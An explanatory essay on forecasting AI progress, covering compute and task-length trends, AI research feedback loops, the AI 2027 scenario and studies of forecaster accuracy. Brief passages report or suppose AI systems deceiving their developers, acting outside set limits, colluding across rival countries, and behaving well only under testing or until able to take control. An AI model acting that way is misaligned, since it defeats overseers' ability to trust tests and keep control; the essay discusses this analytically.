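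The curve that people most often extrapolate for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Going from 16-hour tasks, about the longest METR can measure reliably, to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) requires 3.4 doublings, which would take two years at the older rate and ten months at the newer one.

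Both answers extrapolate a trend, which assumes that whatever lengthened the tasks will continue. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the inputs to AI development have grown. The computing used to train models has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of the leading companies two- to threefold. Better methods have also reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

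A rough calculation shows how much depends on the chips. Suppose that task length follows "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If compute then stopped growing and efficiency went on as before, effective compute would grow only threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale that is

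ln 3 / ln 13.5 = 0.42

of the old pace, so a doubling that used to take four months would take nine and a half.

The real slowdown would probably be worse, because efficiency would also improve more slowly. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. There is also evidence that many improvements in method help mainly in very large models, so a company that could not afford to train larger models would gain less from its researchers' ideas.

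Spending on AI can't keep growing rapidly forever. If it were 0.1% of a country's output and tripled every year, it would reach 24% after five years. Before then, chips would have to become much cheaper, AI would have to make the economy much larger, or spending would have to slow. Data centres also need land, electricity and local acceptance. According to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

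All of these would make the extrapolation too fast, but it would be too slow if AI took over more of the research that improves AI.

### Whether AI can speed up its own progress

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would be true. Their criterion is what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or chips.

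Let A be the efficiency of AI methods and C the capability of AI systems. The growth rate of A is the amount of new improvement each year divided by A. For the growth rate to rise as A rises, a 1% increase in A must increase the yearly amount of improvement by more than 1%. Economists call such a percentage response an elasticity. Better methods affect further improvement in two ways:

- directly, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find
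- through AI, because better methods produce more capable systems, which then do more of the research.

The second effect is a product of two elasticities, that of C with respect to A and that of new improvement with respect to C. Acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvement) > 1.

If the direct effect is 0.4, a product of 0.5 gives a total of 0.9, and growth gradually slows toward zero, however clever the machines are. A product of 0.7 gives a total of 1.1, and growth speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Good overlooked this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

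To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (extra research from capability) × (extra capability from better methods) > 1.

The first term is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on Epoch's index, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

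Nobody has properly measured how much productivity rises per point. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and compare it with early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. To reach 15%, the staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

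The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Estimates of how fast methods improve range from threefold a year for the first phase of training to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If the tenfold figure were right and research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to 7%, which is below the 9%. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold, but the companies don't publish the spending figures needed to check.

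The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of those last 4 would be worth more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation leaves out the revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips.

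Progress could still be fast below the threshold, but it would depend on people continuing to add chips, money and staff, which they have been doing very quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration might begin and then stall. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half of the computing, and AI improves one step until it needs none. The total computing halves, and no further progress on that step can reduce it. Other improvements have natural limits too. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed. AI may help most where results are quick to check, such as making a program faster, and least where researchers need months and judgement to tell a good idea from a bad one.

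Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at mathematics, software and its own training methods while hospitals, factories and law courts change little. People who watch the laboratories and people who watch the economy would then keep disagreeing about whether anything unusual was happening.

### *AI 2027* and its timeline

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which several variables change and affect one another. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its research, and each generation of agents helps to build the next. China steals one of the models. The Americans fear falling behind, so they are reluctant to slow down even when they find signs that their latest system is deceiving them. The public becomes alarmed, the government takes a larger role, and the story has two endings, depending on whether the people in charge decide to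 slow down. In the worse ending, the American and Chinese systems, each meant to defend its own country, make a deal with each other.

The scenario includes the research loop, the rivalry between states, and some of the reactions that Schubert says forecasters forget. It covers less of what developers learn when millions of people use their systems for ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this learning drives much of the progress.

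The main criticism was of the forecasting model published with the story. One version assumed that AI task lengths would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many of them take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

months in total. With d at 4.5 months, AI would be able to do tasks of any length after 45 months, whatever it could do at the start. Critics objected that a model built this way largely assumes its conclusion.

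The next table gives the time until AI can do a task that takes a person a month of work. It shows that this time depends only weakly on what AI can do now.

| Task length at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

With steady doubling, starting 900 times further back delays the result by 44 months. With shrinking doublings it costs only 11.

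The AI Futures Project expected doublings to get shorter because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and because better AI should speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this second effect, which is a feedback loop. But shortening each doubling by a fixed 10% assumes a strong loop and doesn't let scarce chips or harder-to-find ideas weaken it. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that represented research and computing separately, and forecast fully automated programming about three years later than it had before.

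In early 2026 the group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event set at the end of 2027 in the scenario would happen in spring 2029. This projection also holds a rate fixed, but in April 2026 the group estimated that task lengths were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than METR's original trend.

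The scenario predicted one institutional change too late. The American Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. But social forecasts in this field have usually been less accurate than technical ones. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay about what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that Kokotajlo has conceded this.

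### How people reacted in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor count on people to intervene, while Soares, in his exchange with Carlsmith, expected them to waste any warning. Events in 2026 gave some evidence for each view.

Some developers did pause training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models, after its systems had acted outside the limits set for them. Staff at AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Several states passed laws on advanced AI, including New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving the industry alone, reacted to the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

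Residents who fight data centres usually worry about noise, water and electricity bills, and few are thinking about superintelligence. But if they get enough projects cancelled, they slow the growth of computing. A forecaster who listed only reactions to the danger of AI would have missed this effect.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump refused to slow the industry down. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. By Sinha's count, worries about AI safety have taken over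 public debate about once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023.

The pauses count against the view that people will do nothing. They came after visible failures, much as Carlsmith expected when he allowed for warning shots in his estimate. But a company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume, and its decision depends partly on its rivals. It would lose little by pausing if they all paused too, but it may lose customers and influence if they carry on, which is roughly why Anthropic changed its policy. A forecaster who treats each company's caution as fixed will therefore misjudge what the companies do together.

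It is also unclear what prompted the pauses. If OpenAI stopped because people had predicted disaster, the predictions were partly self-defeating. If it stopped because its own systems had just misbehaved, it might not react to a danger that gave no early sign, such as a system that behaved well until it could take control. The failures of 2026 were visible and left time to respond, so they provide little evidence about that case.

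Nobody knows how much the pauses reduced the risk, because nobody can rerun the year without them. Forecasters who relied on Anthropic's pledge were wrong by the end of February 2026, and those who began the year sure that no leading company would voluntarily stop training were wrong by August.

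## What a forecaster without domain knowledge cannot check

Forecasts about AI draw on facts from many fields, including how doctors choose software, how cheap chips can become and how long a drug trial takes. Hardly anyone knows all of these fields well. Critics who say that forecasters know too little can put their case as an argument:

1. A forecast about a technology rests on claims about how things work in some field.
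2. A forecaster without domain knowledge cannot tell which of those claims are false.
3. A long-range forecast gives her no feedback that would expose a false claim in time for her to correct it.
4. So her forecast deserves little trust.

A forecaster's ignorance of a field is a reason not to trust her claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. She may be right by luck, and somebody else may check her claims for her.

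A forecaster also needs domain knowledge for several different tasks. Suppose that in 2000 somebody forecasts how fast computers will be in 2020. To make the forecast, she has to know what made past computers faster and whether those methods can still produce gains. To interpret new evidence, she has to know whether a year of unusually quick progress came from a lasting improvement or from a trick that works only once. In 2020 she has to judge whether the forecast came true, which depends on what "fast" means, since a chip can do more calculations per second without running most programs any faster. Some forecasts take much less knowledge to judge than to make. Even people who had no idea whether a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997 could see afterward that it had.

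### Dan Luu's study of futurists

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded futurists' predictions. To avoid choosing his own examples, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to grade. He graded them as written, so a prediction that something "may" happen did not count, because nothing could prove it false, and a prediction that joined several claims with "and" failed if any of them was false. Everyone on the list whom he could score did badly, so he added some people whose forecasts he remembered as accurate, including Steve Yegge and Bryan Caplan.

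| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% (4.5 of 9) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | His bets, by his own count | 100% (23 of 23) |

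Luu also read memos that Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. The memos gave too few dates for him to score their predictions, but he found their general picture uncannily accurate. For example, the executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other programs, as Windows was, and to become more important as a platform than any operating system.

Luu concluded that the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. The accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. Yegge, for instance, thought readers of Luu's earlier review had scored his predictions too generously.

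One of Dixon's errors came from a shallow understanding. He expected phone calls to become so cheap that companies would stop keeping track of individual calls, because the tracking would cost too much by comparison. But a three-minute call on an ordinary digital line carries about 1.4 million bytes of sound, while a record of who called whom, when and for how long takes about a hundred. The record would cost more than the call only if storing a byte cost more than ten thousand times as much as sending one. Dixon also expected storage to become much cheaper, so his forecasts contradicted each other.

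### What the curve for computer chips hid

Luu's most detailed example is the future of computer chips as it looked around 2000. Kurzweil held that computing power per dollar grew exponentially and that the growth rate was rising. According to Luu, most of the points in one of Kurzweil's charts came from silicon chips, but one came from a much older technology and lay so far below the rest that the fitted curve had to bend upwards.

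A small, steady rise in a growth rate makes a large difference in the long run. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. If the number of doublings per year also rises by 5% annually, it grows about 95,000-fold. After the first five years the two forecasts differ by only 20%, which a few noisy measurements could easily hide. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know what is driving the growth.

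Chip companies had recently been beating the industry's published schedule, but by methods that engineers did not expect to last. For decades, smaller transistors had also needed proportionally less power, so designers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Engineers expected this to end soon, and they knew that signal delays in the wires between transistors would become a bigger problem, because the wires do not get faster as transistors shrink. Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered these problems, so even a student could have corrected a futurist who read the recent progress as acceleration.

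Kurzweil can partly defend his forecasts because his curve measured calculations per dollar, which he maintained in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) had stayed on course through 2008. He argued that when one way of making computers reaches its limits, engineers look for another. Armstrong and colleagues also regard continued exponential growth in computing as the best-supported part of his work. But many of his predictions were about what people would do with computers, and for those it mattered whether cheaper calculations came from faster processors or from many slow ones running in parallel.

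Luu found a similar weakness in "Bio Anchors", an Open Philanthropy report that estimated when AI would transform the world based on how much computing that might take. By Luu's account, the report's final probability ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if it becomes free, and the figure used for that variable did not come from a chip expert. He would have trusted a plain guess at least as much. But an explicit model has an advantage over a guess, because a chip engineer can see exactly which number to check.

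### How much Luu's comparison can show

Luu's low scores for the futurists are better evidence than his high scores for the experts, because he chose the experts he remembered as accurate. Suppose 1,000 engineers made predictions in 2004 and one in twenty did well by luck. Fifty of them would now have an impressive record, and anyone who studied those fifty would find they all knew a lot about engineering. To learn whether knowledge improves forecasts, a researcher would have to choose people for their knowledge and then count both hits and misses.

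Luu was aware of this problem, and replied that Yegge had continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge gave. That makes luck a less likely explanation for Yegge's record, but Luu did not count the later predictions, and Yegge's record doesn't show how accurate other knowledgeable people were whom nobody remembers. At Microsoft, Steve Ballmer had information as good as that of the executives who wrote the memos, yet he wrongly said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

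The comparison is also uneven because Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead in his own industry and expected moderate changes, while Kurzweil looked up to twenty years ahead and expected the whole of society to change. Luu answers that futurists' near-term predictions also generally score well below 50%. But Yegge's score is based on only nine predictions, so one more hit or miss would move it by 11 points. Yegge and the Microsoft executives also had company data that outsiders could not see. Luu says that after he joined Google in 2013, many trends that had looked mysterious from outside seemed fairly obvious. Some of the insiders' advantage may therefore have come from better data rather than deeper understanding.

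Ignorance of other people's fields cannot fully explain Kurzweil's score, because he also made failed predictions about speech recognition, a field in which he is an expert. In 1982 he founded a company to build a typewriter that would take dictation, and he expected to have it by 1985. He later predicted that most text in 2009 would be created through speech recognition, but people were still typing.

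### Four grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil rates his own forecasts very differently. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and found 115 entirely correct. Another 12 were "essentially correct", by which he meant they would probably come true within a year or two. Together these make up 86%, a figure he repeated to Fortune (2017). An earlier count, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, divided the same book's forecasts into 108 predictions and put his score at 102, or 94%.

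Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to grade the same forecasts, which they divided into 172 statements. They counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", for a total of 42%. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the assessments, but giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of its assessments true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues trust this group less because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomized.

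Kurzweil did worse on more distant dates. In a later exercise, 34 volunteers graded his 1999 predictions for 2019 and rated 12% true and another 12% weakly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

With these figures, we can roughly explain why Luu's 7% is so far from Kurzweil's 86%. About 60% of the items on Luu's list concern 2019, and the rest concern around 2009. If the volunteers' success rates held for that mixture, Kurzweil would have scored 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 42%, or about 31%. If only the statements they called "true" counted, he would have scored 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 27%, or 18%.

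| Grading | Share correct | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own, for 2009 | 86% | |
| Nine volunteers, same book and year | 42% | 44 points |
| Volunteers' rates with Luu's mixture of dates | 31% | 11 points |
| The same without "weakly true" | 18% | 13 points |
| Luu's own | 7% | 11 points |

The later dates on Luu's list account for about 11 of the 79 points between the two grades. Another 11 may come from Luu's strictness or from the way Wikipedia selected and summarized the predictions. Even if all of those come from the choice of list, at least 57 points come from how the graders divided up, read and marked the predictions. Taking the steps in another order would change the figures somewhat, but the choice of list would still not be the main cause.

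Two predictions show how the graders could differ so much. Kurzweil predicted that computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He called this essentially correct because people wore small music players on their clothes, but Luu failed it because only the book-sized computer existed. Kurzweil also passed his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, because he had never said they would be common. Luu objected to giving credit for augmented-reality glasses on that basis, since pilots already had head-mounted displays when Kurzweil wrote the book.

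Dividing the text into predictions differently also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which made a wrong forecast of the road system look half right. In the discussion *What are the most interesting and useful conclusions we can reasonably draw*, one contributor defended counting such trivial successes, arguing that nobody can tell in hindsight which predictions had been trivial, but concluded that the percentage was useful only for comparison with Kurzweil's view of himself.

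Few of these disputes require domain knowledge to settle. An engineer has no special authority on what "common" means, and people who score forecasts in public try to define such terms beforehand. An exception is Kurzweil's prediction that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used". One critic called it false. Kurzweil replied that most image sensors already had vertically stacked circuits, but he also cited a forecast that chips with a newer kind of stacking would make up only 6% of the market by 2015. A grader needs to know something about semiconductors to decide which of these devices the prediction referred to.

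Kurzweil reasonably argues that if a machine first passes for human in conversation in 2033 instead of 2029, he will still have pictured the future better than a critic who expected it to take centuries. That matters to someone deciding whether to take the possibility seriously. But he told Fortune that he began to study technology trends because timing was so important, and someone who invests four years too early may well lose their money.

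### Whether outsiders can find the false claims

A forecaster without domain knowledge can still find many of her false premises, because the facts are easy to look up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which doesn't show how long the longest-lived people will live. A reader could have found this in published statistics without knowing any medicine.

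A forecaster can also ask experts. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years for *Visions*, and he learned that the usual method of making chips would run into limits. But he was wrong about when, and he expected computers based on light, molecules or DNA to replace microprocessors by 2020. In an interview, experts answer the questions the forecaster thinks to ask. Interviews help less when experts contradict each other because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts.

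Kurzweil did get feedback on his forecasts, because he made predictions for 2009 and 2019 as well as larger ones for 2029 and 2099. He judged 86% of his 2009 predictions correct and kept his method. Armstrong and colleagues infer that he does not make good use of feedback, and they would rely on his model of computing more than on his judgement. Other forecasters extend the deadline. Paul Ehrlich wrote in a 1968 book that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and in a later edition he changed this to "1970s and 1980s".

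Experts also forecast poorly when they get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. These spreads don't measure accuracy directly, but when forecasts disagree by decades, most of them must be wrong by many years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* is less pessimistic, concluding that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

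The lack of feedback is a reason to distrust anyone's long-range forecasts. A chip engineer has an advantage on some of the premises because she has tested many claims about chips in her work. But she has never been able to test a claim about human-level AI in the same way, and forecasts of that kind seldom offer the conditions experts need to develop real skill.

### Forecasting without expertise

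Some good forecasts hardly depend on knowing how things work. In the boiler example, Ann knew nothing about valves, yet she was perfectly calibrated because she used the base rate. Caplan won his 23 bets partly by waiting for other people to make overconfident claims and betting against them. He needed to recognize overconfidence, which is easier than understanding every subject people are overconfident about. He was also sometimes lucky. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left a month later.

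But these methods work best when the future resembles the past. Luu notes that Caplan's approach will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. A base rate also requires comparable cases, and choosing them takes domain knowledge, as the Bitcoin projection showed.

A reader can also check the forecaster's track record. If someone has made hundreds of clear predictions and been well calibrated, the reader has a reason to believe the next one without understanding its premises. But the record has to come from similar questions, and nobody has a long record of correct forecasts about catastrophes twenty years ahead.

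### Dreyfus and the Dartmouth proposal

In a well-known case from the history of AI, an outsider forecast better than the experts. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They expected ten people to make a "significant advance" in two months on at least one of a set of problems that included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Rochester had designed one of IBM's first computers and Shannon had founded information theory, so the group was as well placed as anyone to know what computers could do.

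Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organized but very wrong, because the tasks proved far harder than the organizers thought. The organizers had solved difficult problems before by building simple models and improving them, and they presumably expected this to work again. Computers could already do arithmetic that people found hard, and nobody yet knew that understanding a sentence would be much harder for a machine. The organizers' mistake is clearer in the confidence of the whole plan than in its promise of a "significant advance" on one problem, which they could defend as modest and arguably achievable in a good summer.

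Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He also gave good reasons. Human language is full of ambiguities that people resolve from context, often without noticing, and the programs of the time had no way to do this.

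But Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that computers might be near their limit and that progress would require machines that were not digital. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players, and today's language models, which handle a great deal of ambiguity, run on digital chips. Dreyfus saw why the methods of 1965 would fail but did not foresee that researchers would invent others. Erdil's forecasters similarly treated methods as fixed when they judged AI by what it could already do.

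The Dreyfus case is an objection to trusting experts automatically, but a weaker one to the argument about checking premises. A forecast that machines will soon understand language depends on claims about both computers and language. The Dartmouth organizers were experts on computers. Dreyfus knew less about computers, but he had read the AI research closely and noticed things about human understanding that the organizers had missed. He was not a domain expert, but he knew enough to check the premise that failed. People also remember this case because the outsider was right. Armstrong and colleagues think that most outsiders who contradict a field are wrong, and that readers in 1965 had good grounds to doubt Dreyfus. In their view, the computer scientists should at least have become less certain and watched to see whether the pattern he described continued.

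Their rule that a non-expert's forecast should be judged only by its argument is hard to follow, because readers who admire an author easily come to admire the author's opinions too. They suggest reading the forecast without knowing who wrote it, or imagining that it came from Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If changing the name makes the argument seem better or worse, the reader was judging the author.

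Under this rule, a reader without domain knowledge has the same difficulty as the forecaster, because she can't judge every premise either. But she can pick out the premises that matter most and ask specialists about them. In 1965, she might have asked a linguist whether Dreyfus was right about ambiguity and a computer scientist whether any program could handle it.

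## When domain experts forecast well and when they do not

Specialists can often say whether a premise is true today, but they may be much worse at predicting what happens next. In early 2011, protests spread from Tunisia to Egypt and other countries, surprising governments around the world. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that his analysts had known about the pressures behind the unrest and had often reported them. But those pressures had existed for years or even decades, and nobody could predict which event would set off a revolt, or when.

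In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock compare revolutions with earthquakes. Geologists understand earthquakes but no longer expect to predict when and where one will happen. Their knowledge still helps builders know what to prepare for.

Marc Koehler, a diplomat who became a superforecaster, also "bombed" on questions about his own specialty, China, by Hickman's account. He did much better on Africa, where he had never worked, and caught up on China only after deliberately working against his own biases. Hickman argues that people who know a subject in detail find it harder to notice when events have made their picture of it wrong. One forecaster's record is weak evidence about experts in general, but it shows that someone can know a field well and still forecast it poorly.

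### Tasks that suit experts

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experts have good judgement. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced the disagreement to the kinds of expert each group of researchers had studied. Decision-making researchers had mostly tested people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognition researchers had mostly tested people in static fields, such as physicists.

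Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite Shanteau's review, in which astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers will pay what they owe but bad at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have such uneven skill, so a job title is a poor guide to who will forecast well.

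They also say that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is coming and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that practice teaches people only if they get prompt and accurate feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did, though at first they couldn't explain how. The infections produced visible signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. A stock trader has plenty of practice but no reliable signs, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A fire commander in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage has the opposite problem, because the building obeys the laws of physics but he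 has never seen one fail this way.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true. This apparent success must have made him very confident. Confidence comes largely from how consistent the evidence seems, so an expert can't use it to tell a skilled intuition from a bad one.

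Both conditions apply to intuition and matter less for someone who can calculate. An astronomer can predict an eclipse that nobody now alive will see, because astronomers have tested the laws she uses on thousands of other occasions.

### A test score and a catastrophe

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to predict how many of 500 fixed programming problems the company's next model will solve three months from now. Another expert has to give the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table's left column paraphrases Shanteau's features as Armstrong and colleagues reproduce them. The other entries are rough judgements.

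| Experts do better when | Test score in three months | AI catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | Yes for the problems, no for the model | No |
| They judge things and not behaviour | Mostly | No: people and AI systems both react |
| They agree on what they are looking at | Yes | No |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Fairly | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | No: one error could be final |
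| The task repeats | With every new model | No |
| They get feedback | Within months | Not on the catastrophe itself |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes: a computer marks the answers | Only for some premises |
| They can divide the problem into parts | Yes | Yes, but they disagree about how |
| They have decision aids | Yes, such as results from smaller models | Few |

The engineer also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Results from earlier models give her some reliable signs, and she soon finds out whether she read them correctly. If her company adopts an entirely new training method, she will be in the same position as the fire commander.

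Nobody has had practice at forecasting AI catastrophes. Armstrong and colleagues advise experts in this position to break the problem down as far as possible, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. That lets specialists check the parts, but it doesn't produce an objective answer. Hickman divided the question in two plausible ways and got 16.1% using her own figures for Carlsmith's premises, but 1.7% using a colleague's scheme of motive, means and opportunity.

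Some feedback about AI may be misleading, like the physician's. If an AI system behaves well only while people are testing it, its developers will get prompt results and grow more confident with each one, even though the results don't show how the system behaves outside tests.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters is in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly 20 years, he collected forecasts from 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three outcomes. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts rated how likely each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10. They answered roughly 28,000 questions.

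Tetlock compared them with a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would on average give each outcome the same chance. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimp and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their sure things did not. (The reviewer counts 82,361 predictions, probably by counting all three outcomes of each question.)

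Style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while qualifications and access to secret information did not. Tetlock called people who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves "foxes". Foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes a simple forecasting rule, by a small margin, while hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that experts who strongly wanted definite answers were especially likely to exaggerate their success at long-range forecasts within their own specialty.

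Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record, admires Tetlock's book but thinks it is unfair to experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, on which any economist would beat a random guess. He also supplied sensible options to choose from. A random guess among three growth bands is right a third of the time, but someone who has to make up a growth rate from nothing may say 400%. This is a good objection to the conclusion that experts know nothing. It doesn't defend them against the comparison with the simple rule, which did slightly better on the same questions.

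Gardner and Tetlock concede in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the study also did not capture how well experts make conditional forecasts. An economist who is wrong about next year's growth may still know how a tax cut would affect it. Warnings and most policy advice are conditional forecasts.

The participants also had little reason to try their hardest. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody could win or lose in public. The IARPA tournament that began in 2011 had public winners. It scored forecasters repeatedly on more than 200 questions, and the volunteers on Tetlock's team were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. The top 2% did just as well the following year, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky.

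The tournament showed that people can learn to forecast politics over short periods if someone scores their forecasts, which changes what the 2005 study means. Kahneman and Klein had taken that study as a sign that long-range political forecasting is impossible, because history depends on too many accidents. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. They may well be right about forecasts over decades.

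It is less clear that generalists do this better than specialists. Hickman notes that the 2005 study never compared experts with superforecasters. In later studies, superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of intelligence analysts, but researchers disagree about whether the way the forecasts were combined explains the gap.

### Scott Armstrong's claim about expertise

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong who studied AI predictions) made a broader claim 25 years before Tetlock's book. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), he argued that expertise beyond a low level, which people can reach quickly, does not help them forecast change, and he advised hiring the cheapest expert.

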